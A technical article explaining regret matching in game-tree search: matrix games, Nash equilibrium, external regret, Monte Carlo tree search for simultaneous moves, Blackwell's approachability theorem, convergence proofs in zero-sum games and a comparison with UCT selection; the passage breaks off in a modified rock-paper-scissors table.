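# Regret matching in game-tree search and its convergence in two-player zero-sum games

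## Simultaneous moves, mixed strategies and regret

Regret matching is a rule for choosing actions at random in a repeated game. For each action, the player keeps a tally of how much more they would have earned so far by always choosing it. The player then picks each action with a probability proportional to its tally, leaving out any action whose tally is negative. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced the rule in 2000. Algorithms derived from it have had their best-known successes in poker, including the programs Cepheus and Libratus (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026, *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*). Programs also use regret matching to search ahead in games where both sides move at once. Such games need random play, unlike chess. A perfect chess player could announce every reply in advance without doing any worse, but a player who did that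 in rock, paper, scissors could lose every round.

### Matrix games and equilibrium

A matrix game, often called a normal-form game, is a one-shot game in which both players choose at the same time and a table gives the payoffs. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so each cell needs only one number. In the game below, each entry is the row player's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
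|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 |

In every cell, one of the players could do better by switching moves. If the row player always plays Top, a column player who notices will answer Right, and the row player will lose 1 every time. Always playing Bottom is no better, because the column player will then answer Left. The column player likewise loses 2 by predictably playing Left and 1 by predictably playing Right.

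Players can resolve this problem with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over a player's actions. Suppose the row player chooses Top with probability p. The average payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 against Left and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against Right. As p grows, the first rises and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 2/5, where both are 1/5. Similarly, if the column player chooses Left with probability q, Top earns the row player 3q − 1 and Bottom earns 1 − 2q. The larger of these is lowest at q = 2/5, where both are again 1/5.

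So the strategy (2/5, 3/5) guarantees the row player 1/5 on average, and the same probabilities let the column player limit the average loss to 1/5. This number is the value of the game, which von Neumann's minimax theorem shows exists for every finite two-player zero-sum game. Rhoads and Bartholdi (2012), in *The Game of Pure Strategy is solved!*, give the formula (ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d) for the value of a 2×2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) and no stable cell. Here it gives (2 − 1)/(2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1/5.

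A best response is a strategy that earns as much as possible against a given strategy of the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by deviating alone. In this game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to play (2/5, 3/5). This solution is cautious because the row player earns 1/5 a round on average against any opponent, even one who always plays Left, against whom Top would earn 2 a round.

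Algorithms that learn by repetition usually get close to an equilibrium without reaching it, so analyzing them requires a measure of closeness. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. If both players choose between their actions by tossing a fair coin, the row player's average payoff is 1/4. The row player could raise this to 1/2 by switching to Top, and the column player could lower it to 0 by switching to Right. Each can gain 1/4, so their strategies form a 1/4-equilibrium.

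The exploitability of a single strategy is how far it falls short of the value of the game against a best-responding opponent. The row player's coin toss earns 0 in the worst case, which is 1/5 below the value. The column player's coin toss lets the row player earn up to 1/2, which is 3/10 above the value. Always playing Top has an exploitability of 6/5.

Published figures need careful comparison because papers use different conventions. Nguyen and colleagues report the duality gap, the sum of the two players' shortfalls, which is 1/2 for the coin-tossers. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) uses NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating, which equals the duality gap in a zero-sum game. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) halves this sum and calls the result exploitability, which is 1/4 for the coin-tossers. *StratFormer*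 (2026) defines exploitability for a single strategy, relative to the equilibrium value, and reports half of NashConv as the figure per player.

### External regret

Suppose the two players play the game repeatedly. External regret is the total payoff a player would have received by playing one fixed action in every past round, minus the total payoff the player actually received. Here are four rounds of the example game from the row player's side.

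| Round | Row plays | Column plays | Row earns | Top would earn | Bottom would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | Right | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | Bottom | Right | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | Top | Right | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | Bottom | Left | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | | | −2 | −1 | 2 |

The regret for Top is −1 − (−2) = 1 and the regret for Bottom is 2 − (−2) = 4. Kovařík and Lisý (2017), in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, call the largest of these numbers the external regret of the whole sequence of plays. Here it is 4, or 1 per round on average. Regret can also be negative. By switching actions at good moments, the column player earned 2 over the same rounds. Playing Right every time would have earned 0 and playing Left every time would have lost 2, so the regrets are −2 for Right and −4 for Left.

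Regret compares the row player's payoff with what one action would have earned if played in every round, not with the 5 that a player who foresaw every move could have earned. The comparison keeps the opponent's moves fixed, although a real opponent would presumably have played differently against an unbroken run of Bottom. Becker and Sunberg use a smoother definition, in which regret is a difference of expected payoffs under each round's mixed strategies rather than of payoffs from the actions actually played. A search program that has only sampled moves must use a calculation closer to the one in the table.

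### The average strategy and the latest one

A learning player may use a different mixed strategy in every round. The average strategy is the mean of all the strategies so far, and the last iterate is the strategy of the latest round. Their exploitability can differ greatly. For example, a row player might play Top with certainty in rounds 1 and 2 and Bottom with certainty in rounds 3, 4 and 5. Each of these strategies has an exploitability of 6/5, but their average, (2/5, 3/5), is the equilibrium strategy and has an exploitability of zero. To play the average, the player makes a new random draw each time, choosing Top with probability 2/5. An observant opponent could exploit a player who repeated the five-round sequence instead.

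A claim that an algorithm converges can refer to the players' average strategies or to their latest ones. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish the two by applying the duality gap to each pair separately. The classical guarantees for regret matching concern the average, so a program that relies on them must store a running sum of its strategies alongside the regrets. Some programs instead count how often they chose each action. Kovařík and Lisý show that these observed frequencies and the average strategy agree in the limit with probability 1.

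### Trees of matrix games

In a simultaneous-move game with multiple turns, both players see the current state and choose their moves at the same time. Their pair of moves, called the joint action, determines the next state. Each state in which they choose is therefore a matrix game, and each cell of the matrix leads either to the end of the game, with a payoff, or to another matrix game further down the tree.

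The usual example is Goofspiel, a two-player card game. Each player holds cards numbered 1 to 13, and a third set of the same cards is shuffled to serve as prizes. One prize is turned up at a time, each player bids a card from their hand, and the higher bid wins the prize and its points, though rules for ties vary. Both bid cards are then discarded. Goofspiel is still used as a benchmark. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tests algorithms on versions with three to five cards, in which the number of situations a player can tell apart ranges from 114 to 347,810.

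Rhoads and Bartholdi point out that every deterministic strategy in Goofspiel loses badly to some counter-strategy. An opponent who can predict the next bid plays the card one higher, or the 1 if the bid will be a 13, and so loses only one round. For example, a player who always bids the card equal to the prize would lose to this opponent by 78 points to 13.

An endgame that they mention shows how one state of the tree becomes a matrix. The prizes 12 and 13 remain. The first player holds 2 and 4, the second holds 1 and 3, and the 13 has just been turned up. After this round each has one card left, so the last round plays itself. If the first player bids 4 against 1, that wins 13 points but leaves the 2 to face the 3 for the final prize, a net lead of 1. Working out the other three cells in the same way gives this table of final point differences:

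| | Second bids 1 | Second bids 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **First bids 4** | 1 | 25 |
| **First bids 2** | 25 | −1 |

Always bidding the 4 guarantees a win, but by only one point. The equilibrium strategy bids the 4 with probability 0.52 and is worth 12.52 points on average. Solving the state one level up, where each hand has three cards, requires only this value for the cell that leads here, after averaging over which prize comes next.

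Backward induction starts at the ends of the game and works upwards. At each state, it fills the matrix with the values of the states below, solves it and passes the value up. It solves larger matrices with a linear program, which chooses probabilities for the row player's actions to make a number v as large as possible while keeping the average payoff at least v against every column. The result is an equilibrium for the whole game and from every state onwards, including states that good players would never reach.

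The minimax search used in chess programs does not work here, because it lets one player see the other's move first. In the 2×2 game above, it would return −1 if the column player moves second and 1 if the row player does, although the true value is 1/5. Not every state requires a mixed strategy, though. For Goofspiel with five cards and a prize order known in advance, *Algorithms for Computing Strategies in Two-Player Simultaneous Move Games* (Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues, 2016) reports an equilibrium that randomises in 321 of 18,426 states, including the opening bid.

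Backward induction requires a lot of computation. With at most m actions for one player, n for the other and d rounds, its running time grows like (mn)^(d−1) times the time needed to solve one linear program, according to Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues in *Using Double-Oracle Method and Serialized Alpha-Beta Search for Pruning*. With ten actions each and six rounds, that means ten billion linear programs. In the 2016 experiments, plain backward induction on seven-card Goofspiel with a known prize order visited 32 million states and took more than two and a half hours. Pruning cut this to under three minutes when only winning, drawing or losing counted, but helped less when the players maximised points. Adding an eighth card makes the full tree about 64 times larger.

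Rhoads and Bartholdi solved Goofspiel with all 13 cards exactly, up to rounding. There are about 2.4 × 10²⁹ ways to play the game out, but many of them pass through the same remaining cards, so they solved each such position once and stored its value. By their formula, this still requires solving about 10¹¹ matrix games, or half as many using the symmetry between the players. They ran the program on a machine with 640 gigabytes of memory. Storing values would not reduce the work in this way for a game whose positions rarely repeat, and a program with only a few seconds to choose its next move could not use the method.

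### Monte Carlo tree search

Programs in that position sample the tree. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006 and brought computer Go from average amateur level to advanced amateur level, builds up a partial tree from the current state by running many simulated games. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, divide each simulation into four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program moves down through the states it has already stored, using the statistics kept at each node to choose the next move.
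2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node for it.
3. **Rollout.** From there it plays to the end of the game, in the simplest case with random moves.
4. **Backup.** It carries the result back along the path to the root and updates the statistics of every node on the way.

The program can stop whenever its time is up and choose a move using the statistics at the root. It does not need to solve any state exactly, and it spends most of its effort on lines of play that look relevant.

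When both players move at once, only selection has to change fundamentally. In the version that Kovařík and Lisý analyse, every node holds two copies of a selection rule, one for each player. Each copy picks an action without access to the other's choice, the joint action leads to the next node, and the result of the simulation later updates both copies with opposite payoffs. The rule has to find the right mixture of actions, whereas in a turn-based game it can settle on the one move that looks best. It must do so while the matrix is still uncertain, because a cell's estimated value depends on how well the players are choosing in the nodes below it. Regret matching is one candidate selection rule.

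## The regret-matching rule and why it converges in a matrix game

In regret matching, the player keeps a running total for each action, called its cumulative regret. After each round, the player calculates what each action would have earned against the opponent's strategy in that round, subtracts what their own strategy earned, and adds the difference to that action's total.

Let R(a) be the cumulative regret for action a, and let R⁺(a) be R(a) if that is positive and 0 if it is not. The next strategy x gives action a the probability

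x(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions b. With cumulative regrets of 3, 1 and −5, for example, the probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0.

When no action has a positive regret, the formula would divide by zero, so the player needs a default strategy. The theory allows any strategy. Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues (2013), in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games*, and Becker and Sunberg both use the uniform strategy, which makes every action equally likely. The player always uses the default in the first round and may use it again later. For example, the column player who had regrets of −2 and −4 after the four sampled rounds above would go back to an even mix.

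The rule has no parameters to tune. Multiplying every payoff by 100 multiplies every regret by 100 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, and adding a constant to every payoff changes neither. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, list this as one reason the method is popular in practice.

A simpler rule is to always play the action with the highest cumulative regret. Farina's MIT lecture notes, *Learning in Games* (2023), give a sequence of payoffs on which this rule fails. Two actions have payoffs of 0 and 1/2 in the first round, then 1 and 0, then 0 and 1, and continue to alternate. A player who starts with the first action and then follows this rule picks the wrong action in every round and earns nothing. Either action alone would have earned about half a point per round, so the regret grows linearly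 with the number of rounds. On the same sequence, a regret-matching player earns about 1.2 in the first five rounds. From the third round on, this player splits the probability between the two actions and so always collects part of the payoff.

### Four rounds of the example game

In the 2×2 game from the previous section, Top earns the row player 2 against Left and −1 against Right, and Bottom earns −1 against Left and 1 against Right. Suppose both players use regret matching, start with an even mix and update at the same time, using exact expected payoffs rather than sampled moves. The table gives the strategies they use in each round and their cumulative regrets at the end of it.

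| Round | Row plays (Top, Bottom) | Column plays (Left, Right) | Row's regrets afterwards | Column's regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.25, 1.75) | (−3.25, 0.25) |
| 3 | (1/8, 7/8) | (0, 1) | (−1.5, 2) | (−1.875, 0.25) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−3.5, 2) | (0.125, 0.25) |

In round 1, Top would have earned the row player 0.5 against the column player's even mix, Bottom would have earned 0, and the row player's own mix earned 0.25. The regrets are 0.25 for Top and −0.25 for Bottom. Only Top has a positive regret, so the row player chooses it with certainty in round 2, even though its lead is small. The column player moves to Right for the same reason.

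The row player loses 1 by playing Top against Right, whereas Bottom would have earned 1. This adds 2 to the regret for Bottom, which rises to 1.75, while the regret for Top stays at 0.25. In round 3, the row player therefore puts a weight of 0.25/2 = 1/8 on Top and 7/8 on Bottom. The column player keeps playing Right because the regret for Left has dropped to −3.25. Bottom does better than Top against Right, so by round 4 the row player puts no weight on Top.

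Meanwhile, the column player's regret for Left rises as the row player plays more Bottom. After round 4 it is positive again, so in round 5 the column player chooses Left with probability 0.125/0.375 = 1/3. In rounds 6 and 7 the column player chooses Left every time. The row player still plays Bottom, because the regret for Top must first rise from −3.5 to above zero. This happens after round 7, and in round 8 the row player chooses Top with probability 0.52.

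In the first four rounds, the row player chooses Top with probability 1/2, 1, 1/8 and 0. None of these is close to the equilibrium probability of 2/5, but their average is 0.406. The column player's average probability for Left is only 1/8, far from 2/5, so the pair of averages is not yet near equilibrium.

### The original procedure and the simpler rule

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proposed regret matching as a way for players to adapt without prediction or full rationality. Unlike the rule above, their main procedure starts from the player's last action, j. For every other action k, the player calculates how much more they would have earned by playing k in all the past rounds in which they played j, leaving the other rounds unchanged. If the average gain per round is positive, the player switches to k with a probability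 equal to that gain divided by a constant μ, which must be large enough that there is always some chance of playing j again.

The four sampled rounds in the previous section show the difference. The row player chose Bottom in rounds 2 and 4 and earned a total of 0 in them. Top would have earned 1, an average gain of 1/4 over the four rounds. After playing Bottom in round 4, the row player would switch to Top with probability 1/20 if μ is 5. The simpler rule uses the unconditional regrets, 1 for Top and 4 for Bottom, and plays Top with probability 1/5 whatever the last move was.

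Hart and Mas-Colell designed the main procedure to reach correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The definition uses an imaginary referee who draws a joint action at random from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player, on hearing their part, would gain by doing something else. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' parts are independent. If all players follow the main procedure, the observed frequencies of joint actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1.

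This result depends on each player having some chance of repeating their previous action. Suppose two players want to make the same choice but start with different ones, and each switches whenever the other action looks better. Both will switch in every round, so their choices will never match. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that no distribution over these two mismatched pairs of actions is a correlated equilibrium. If each player has some chance of staying, eventually one stays while the other switches, so their choices match.

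Hart and Mas-Colell present the rule with unconditional regrets in the discussion at the end of their paper and call it "particularly simple". It requires one number per action, whereas their main procedure requires one for every ordered pair of different actions. The opening bid in Goofspiel with 13 cards therefore requires 13 numbers instead of 156.

The main procedure works if everyone uses it, but an opponent who knew that a player was using it could keep that player's regrets positive. A player who follows the simpler rule ends up with an average regret of zero or below against any opponent. This property is called Hannan consistency, after James Hannan, who found the first procedure with it in 1957. The simpler rule's guarantee is more useful for a search program because each selection rule faces an opponent whose behaviour keeps changing.

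### Blackwell's approachability theorem

Hart and Mas-Colell derived the simpler rule from a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956, and *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) traces regret matching to Blackwell's work. Blackwell studied repeated games in which each round gives the player a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single number. He asked when the player can make the average vector approach a target set, whatever the opponent does.

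His answer applies to any closed, convex target set and uses half-spaces. In two dimensions, a half-space is everything on one side of a straight line. The player can approach the target if and only if, for every half-space that contains it, some mixed strategy keeps the expected payoff vector inside that half-space against every move of the opponent.

The proof also supplies a method of play:

1. Find the point of the target set that is nearest to the current average vector.
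2. Draw a boundary through that point, at right angles to the line that joins it to the average.
3. Play a mixed strategy that keeps the next expected vector on the target's side of the boundary.

For regret, the vector in each round lists how much more each action would have earned than the player's strategy did. The target is the set of vectors with no positive entry, because a player whose average vector lies there has no regret. Replacing the positive entries of the current average with zero gives the nearest point in this set, so the line from that point to the average points in the direction of the positive regrets. Regret matching plays a strategy proportional to those positive regrets, which Farina shows keeps the next vector on the target set's side of the boundary.

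The example game shows what happens. After round 2, the row player's cumulative regrets are (0.25, 1.75), so the strategy for round 3 is (1/8, 7/8). If the column player chooses Left, this strategy earns −0.625 and the round's regrets are (2.625, −0.375). If the column player chooses Right, it earns 0.75 and the regrets are (−1.75, 0.25). Both vectors are at right angles to (0.25, 1.75):

0.25 × 2.625 − 1.75 × 0.375 = 0

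−0.25 × 1.75 + 1.75 × 0.25 = 0

The column player can push the row player's vector of positive regrets sideways, but not further in the direction it already points. A sideways step adds little to the length of a long vector. For example, a walker who takes T one-metre steps, each at right angles to the line back to the start, ends up only √T metres away.

Blackwell's theorem also helps to explain why regret matching has no settings. Follow-the-regularised-leader, a standard online learning method, picks the choice with the best past record after subtracting a penalty for extreme choices. Users normally have to adjust its step size to the scale of the payoffs. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*, prove that a player who uses this method to choose the half-space in each round plays exactly as regret matching does. The step size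 changes only the length of the vector that defines the half-space, not its direction, so it does not affect the strategy.

### Why average regret vanishes

The right angle leads to a short proof, which Farina gives in full and Becker and Sunberg outline. It follows the sum of the squared positive regrets,

Φ = Σ R⁺(a)²,

and shows that this sum, called the potential, cannot grow by more than a fixed amount in one round. Take a round in which the player uses the mixed strategy x and the opponent uses y. Write u(a, y) for the payoff of action a against y, and u(x, y) for the payoff of the player's strategy. The round's regret for a is g(a) = u(a, y) − u(x, y).

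Averaged with the weights x(a), the payoffs u(a, y) give exactly u(x, y). The regrets therefore cancel out:

Σ x(a) g(a) = 0.

This holds for any strategy. Under regret matching, x(a) is also proportional to R⁺(a), so

Σ R⁺(a) g(a) = 0.

If no action has a positive regret, every term of this sum is zero, and the equation holds whatever default strategy the player uses.

After the round, the cumulative regret for action a is R(a) + g(a). Its positive part, squared, is at most (R⁺(a) + g(a))². If R(a) + g(a) is zero or negative, its positive part is 0 and the claim is obvious. If it is positive, then replacing R(a) with R⁺(a) either leaves it alone or makes it larger. Adding up over all the actions gives

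new Φ ≤ Σ (R⁺(a) + g(a))² = old Φ + 2 Σ R⁺(a) g(a) + Σ g(a)².

The middle term, or cross term, is the sum just shown to be zero. Let Δ be the payoff range (the highest payoff in the table minus the lowest), and let |A| be the number of actions. Each regret g(a) lies between −Δ and Δ, so the last term is at most |A|Δ². The potential starts at zero and grows by at most this much each round, so after T rounds it is at most |A|Δ²T.

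The largest cumulative regret cannot exceed the square root of the potential, which is at most Δ√(|A|T). Dividing by T gives the bound on average regret:

average regret ≤ Δ√|A| / √T.

Round 3 of the example illustrates the steps. The row player's regrets before the round are (0.25, 1.75), with a potential of 3.125. The round adds (−1.75, 0.25), whose squares also sum to 3.125. Because the cross term is zero, the squares of the new regrets, (−1.5, 2), sum to 3.125 + 3.125 = 6.25. Dropping the negative entry leaves a potential of 4.

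The cross term also explains why a player who always takes the action with the highest regret fails. In Farina's sequence, that player's cross term is positive from the third round on and grows with the regrets. The potential then increases with the square of the number of rounds, so average regret never falls to zero.

The proof holds for any opponent, even one who changes strategy every round or knows the player's mixed strategy in advance. A regret-matching player therefore earns, on average, at least the value of the game minus an error that shrinks as more rounds are played. Against weak opponents the player can earn much more. If the column player in the example always chooses Left, the row player's regrets after the first round are 1.5 for Top and −1.5 for Bottom. The row player then chooses Top in every later round and earns 2 per round, whereas the equilibrium strategy would earn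 1/5.

The proof uses exact expected payoffs. If the players instead sample their moves, as in tree search, the sampling adds error. Hart and Mas-Colell note that expected regret still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and that no rule can guarantee a better rate in their setting. Even when the other players keep to fixed mixed strategies, the random variation in their moves averages out no faster than that.

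### From low regret to equilibrium

A classical result for zero-sum games connects low regret, a property of one player's record, to equilibrium, which involves a pair of strategies. Farina (2024) proves it in a few lines in the course notes *Learning in games*.

Let u now be the row player's payoff, so the column player's payoff is −u. Over T rounds, the row player's strategies average to x̄ and the column player's average to ȳ. Let ū be the average payoff the row player actually received.

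A fixed action a would have earned the row player an average of u(a, ȳ), because the average of its payoffs against the column player's strategies equals its payoff against their average. The row player's average regret is therefore

max u(a, ȳ) − ū,

where the maximum is over the row player's actions. The column player received −ū on average and would have received −u(x̄, b) by always playing b, so the column player's average regret is

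ū − min u(x̄, b),

with the minimum over the column player's actions. The sum of the two regrets is

max u(a, ȳ) − min u(x̄, b).

The average payoff ū cancels because the row player's gains equal the column player's losses, which is where the proof uses the zero-sum property. The remaining expression is the duality gap of the two average strategies, the difference between what the row player could earn with a best response to ȳ and what x̄ earns against the column player's best response.

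If each player's average regret is at most ε, the duality gap is at most 2ε. When the players use x̄ and ȳ, the row player earns u(x̄, ȳ), which is at least min u(x̄, b), so switching to another strategy could gain the row player no more than the gap. The same holds for the column player, so the average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. Lisý and colleagues state a weaker bound for the same case, slightly more than 4ε. They show that each player's average strategy is within 2ε of the value of the game and then add the two distances, although the argument above limits their sum to 2ε.

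In the example game, the largest regrets after four rounds are 2 for the row player and 0.25 for the column player, or 0.5 and 0.0625 per round, so the duality gap should be 0.5625. Against the column player's average strategy of (1/8, 7/8), the row player's best response is Bottom, which earns 0.75. Against the row player's average strategy of (0.406, 0.594), the column player's best response is Right, which holds the row player to 0.1875. The difference between these payoffs is 0.5625, as predicted. Most of the gap comes from the column player, who chose Right far too often. The row player's average strategy guarantees only 0.0125 less than the game's value of 1/5.

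As this case suggests, a player's own regret does not measure how exploitable that player's average strategy is. The row player has the larger regret because Bottom would have done so well against the column player's mistakes. For the averages to approach equilibrium, both players must have low regret. When the column player always chooses Left, the row player's regret soon becomes negligible, but their average strategy approaches pure Top, which has an exploitability of 6/5.

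The argument also requires both players to measure their regret from the same pairs of strategies. In many programs the players update in turn, so one has already changed strategy when the other computes regrets. The average payoffs in the two formulas then come from different pairings and no longer cancel. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) corrects the theorem by adding to the bound a term that depends on how much each update improves a player's strategy.

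Von Neumann's minimax theorem follows from the same equation. The row player can guarantee min u(x̄, b) by playing x̄, and the column player can hold the row player to max u(a, ȳ) by playing ȳ. The difference between these values is the sum of the average regrets, which regret matching makes arbitrarily small. The most the row player can guarantee therefore equals the least to which the column player can hold the row player. Farina gives a version of this proof in which only one player learns and the other always plays a best response.

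### How many rounds the bound requires

In rock, paper, scissors, each player has three actions. A win pays 1, a loss pays −1 and a tie pays 0, so the payoff range is 2. After T rounds, each player's average regret is at most 2√3/√T, so the duality gap of the average strategies is at most 4√3/√T. Reducing this bound to 0.01 requires √T = 400√3, or 480,000 rounds. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

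This number is partly so high because the proof allows all three regrets in a round to reach the full range of 2 at once, which cannot happen in this game. If a player chooses scissors against rock, the regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors, and their squares sum to 5 instead of 12. No pair of strategies produces a higher sum. Farina states the bound in terms of the largest sum of squares that can occur, which reduces the number of rounds required to 200,000.

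Even that figure describes the worst case and does not predict how long convergence will take. If both players start with the uniform strategy and use exact payoffs, every action earns 0 in the first round. All regrets therefore stay at zero, and the players keep to the uniform default, so they are at the equilibrium from the start. In the 2×2 game, the bound on the average regret after four rounds is 2.12, while the row player's average regret is 0.5. The bound guarantees that regret matching converges in every matrix game, but experiments are a better guide to its speed. Newer variants of the rule have better guarantees, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

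All these results concern the average strategies. In round 4 of the example, the row player chooses Bottom with certainty, which has an exploitability of 6/5, although the average up to that point is almost optimal. The players' latest strategies can keep swinging like this without ever converging.

### Games that are not zero-sum

Outside zero-sum games, low regret no longer leads to Nash equilibrium. Suppose two friends want to spend their evenings together, but one prefers the cinema and the other prefers concerts. Each gets 2 for an evening together at their own favourite, 1 for one at the other's favourite, and 0 if they miss each other. If they alternate together between the two places, each gets 1.5 on average. Always going to their own favourite would have given each of them an average of 1, so both have negative regret.

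Their average strategies, however, are not an equilibrium. Each friend goes to each place half the time. If they chose by independent coin tosses, they would miss each other on half of the evenings and earn an average of only 0.75 each. Either friend could then raise their own average payoff to 1 by always going to their favourite place. Averaging the strategies separately loses the coordination that made the original pattern good for both.

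In a zero-sum game, coordination cannot benefit both players, because their payoffs always add up to zero. The two friends both have negative regret, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game. Zhang and colleagues note that the sum of the players' regrets in such a game is proportional to the duality gap, which cannot be negative.

With more general payoffs, low regret leads to a weaker solution, the coarse correlated equilibrium. A referee again draws joint actions from a known distribution, but each player must now decide whether to follow the referee before hearing any instruction. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better by committing to one fixed action instead. Farina proves that if every player's average regret falls to zero, the distribution of joint play approaches the set of these equilibria.

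A coarse correlated equilibrium can include recommendations that a player would rather not follow. In rock, paper, scissors, suppose a referee tells both players to make the same move, picking each of the three with probability 1/3. Both players earn 0, and a player who committed to any one move in advance would also earn 0 on average, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent will also play rock, and would rather play paper.

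Hart and Mas-Colell give two reasons not to expect simple adaptive rules to find Nash equilibria in general. First, all the players observe the same history, which acts as a coordinating signal, so their choices may not be independent. Second, the set of correlated equilibria has a simple shape, convex with flat sides, while the set of Nash equilibria can be much more complicated.

There are exceptions, such as potential games, in which a single function of the joint action changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when that player changes their own action. Even in the simplest case, where all players receive the same payoff, regret matching can be slow to find a Nash equilibrium. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* shows that it can approach coarse correlated equilibria exponentially faster than Nash equilibria. The paper constructs a two-player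 game with a common payoff in which play has to pass through a long sequence of slightly better outcomes. At each step, one player gradually shifts probability to a new action while the other's strategy stays fixed, and the pair comes close to a Nash equilibrium only near the end of the sequence.

Regret matching+, a variant that resets negative cumulative regrets to zero after every round, does better in potential games. According to *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization* (2026), each player's total regret stays below a constant however long the game lasts. If the players update one after another, their current strategies also approach Nash equilibrium, not only their average strategies.

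## How it differs from choosing the action with the best estimated value

At each node, most tree-search programs record how well each action has done so far and pick the one with the best estimated value, with a bonus for actions they have rarely tried. This works very well in chess and Go, but it can fail when both players move at once, even in a matrix game with three actions per player.

### Upper-confidence selection

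The standard rule of this kind comes from the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds, and must divide a limited number of plays between testing the machines and using the one that looks best. The UCB1 rule (UCB stands for upper confidence bound) picks the action a with the highest score

Q(a) + C √(ln N / n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average payoff from the rounds in which the player chose a, n(a) is the number of those rounds, and N is the total number of rounds. The second term is a bonus for actions with few trials. Suppose that after 100 rounds one action has averaged 0.6 over 90 trials and another 0.5 over 10 trials. With C = 1 their scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so the player tries the second action again.

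If the machines' odds never change, the gambler's expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays. UCT ("UCB applied to trees") uses the same rule at every node of a search tree. The constant C has to suit the scale of the payoffs. In Connect Four with payoffs from 0 to 100, Shafiei Khadem (2010), in *Simultaneous Move Games in General Game Playing*, found that a program with C = 40 won about 90% of the points against one with C = 1 and about two-thirds against one with C = 100.

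AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a variant with a learned prior:

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here c is a constant and P(a) is the probability a neural network gives to action a before the search begins, so the search starts with the moves the network favours. A second output of the network estimates the value of the positions at the edge of the tree, as Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024) explain in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*.

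Decoupled UCT is the usual adaptation of UCT to simultaneous moves. Each player keeps mean values and visit counts for their own actions only, and picks the action with the highest score computed from these statistics alone. When the search ends, the program can play the action with the most visits or turn the visit counts into probabilities. Bošanský and colleagues point out that the first option rules out convergence in any game that requires a mixed strategy, so convergence in those games depends on whether the visit counts approach the right mixture.

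### Why equal values do not determine a mixture

In the 2×2 game from the earlier sections, the equilibrium strategy is (2/5, 3/5) for both players, and against it Top and Bottom each give the row player 1/5. The two values must be equal because if Top gave more than Bottom, the row player would gain by moving probability from Bottom to Top, and the strategies would not be an equilibrium.

A player who knew these values exactly would still not know how to mix the two actions. Any mixture earns 1/5 against the column player's equilibrium strategy, but only the 2:3 mixture protects the row player if the column player deviates, because it makes Left and Right equally good for the column player. The row player cannot work out this mixture from the averages for Top and Bottom, which are each taken over the column player's moves.

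If the column player makes a small error and chooses Left with probability 0.41 instead of 0.4, Top earns 0.23 and Bottom 0.18. A player who always takes the higher value then plays Top every time, and that strategy has an exploitability of 6/5.

The exploration bonus does not lead the search to the right mixture. When the means are equal, UCB1 picks whichever action has fewer visits, so the counts even out at 1:1, the same mixture as a coin toss, which has an exploitability of 1/5 for the row player. Under AlphaZero's formula, equal means lead to visit counts in proportion to the prior, so the search returns the right mixture only if the network's prior already matched it.

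Regret matching can keep playing a mixed strategy because it sets probabilities by the ratio of cumulative regrets. After a million rounds, regrets of 20 for Top and 30 for Bottom average only 0.00002 and 0.00003 per round, but they still give probabilities of 2/5 and 3/5. Further play corrects this ratio. In the worked example, when the row player chose Top too often, the column player turned to Right, which raised the regret for Bottom. The latest strategy may never converge, but the average strategy approaches equilibrium.

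In principle, visit counts could work in a similar way. A player who overuses Top will meet Right more often, which lowers the mean for Top until the player switches to Bottom. The counts could therefore end up at 2:3 even though no single choice is random. The equal-values argument shows only that the current values are not enough, so a counterexample is needed to show that the counts can go wrong too.

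### A game in which UCT settles on the wrong mixture

In *Comparing UCT versus CFR in Simultaneous Games*, for example, Shafiei, Sturtevant and Schaeffer (2009) changed the payoffs of rock, paper, scissors so that the size of a win depends on which move wins. The table shows the row player's points out of 100, and the column player gets the rest.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 50 | 25 | 100 |
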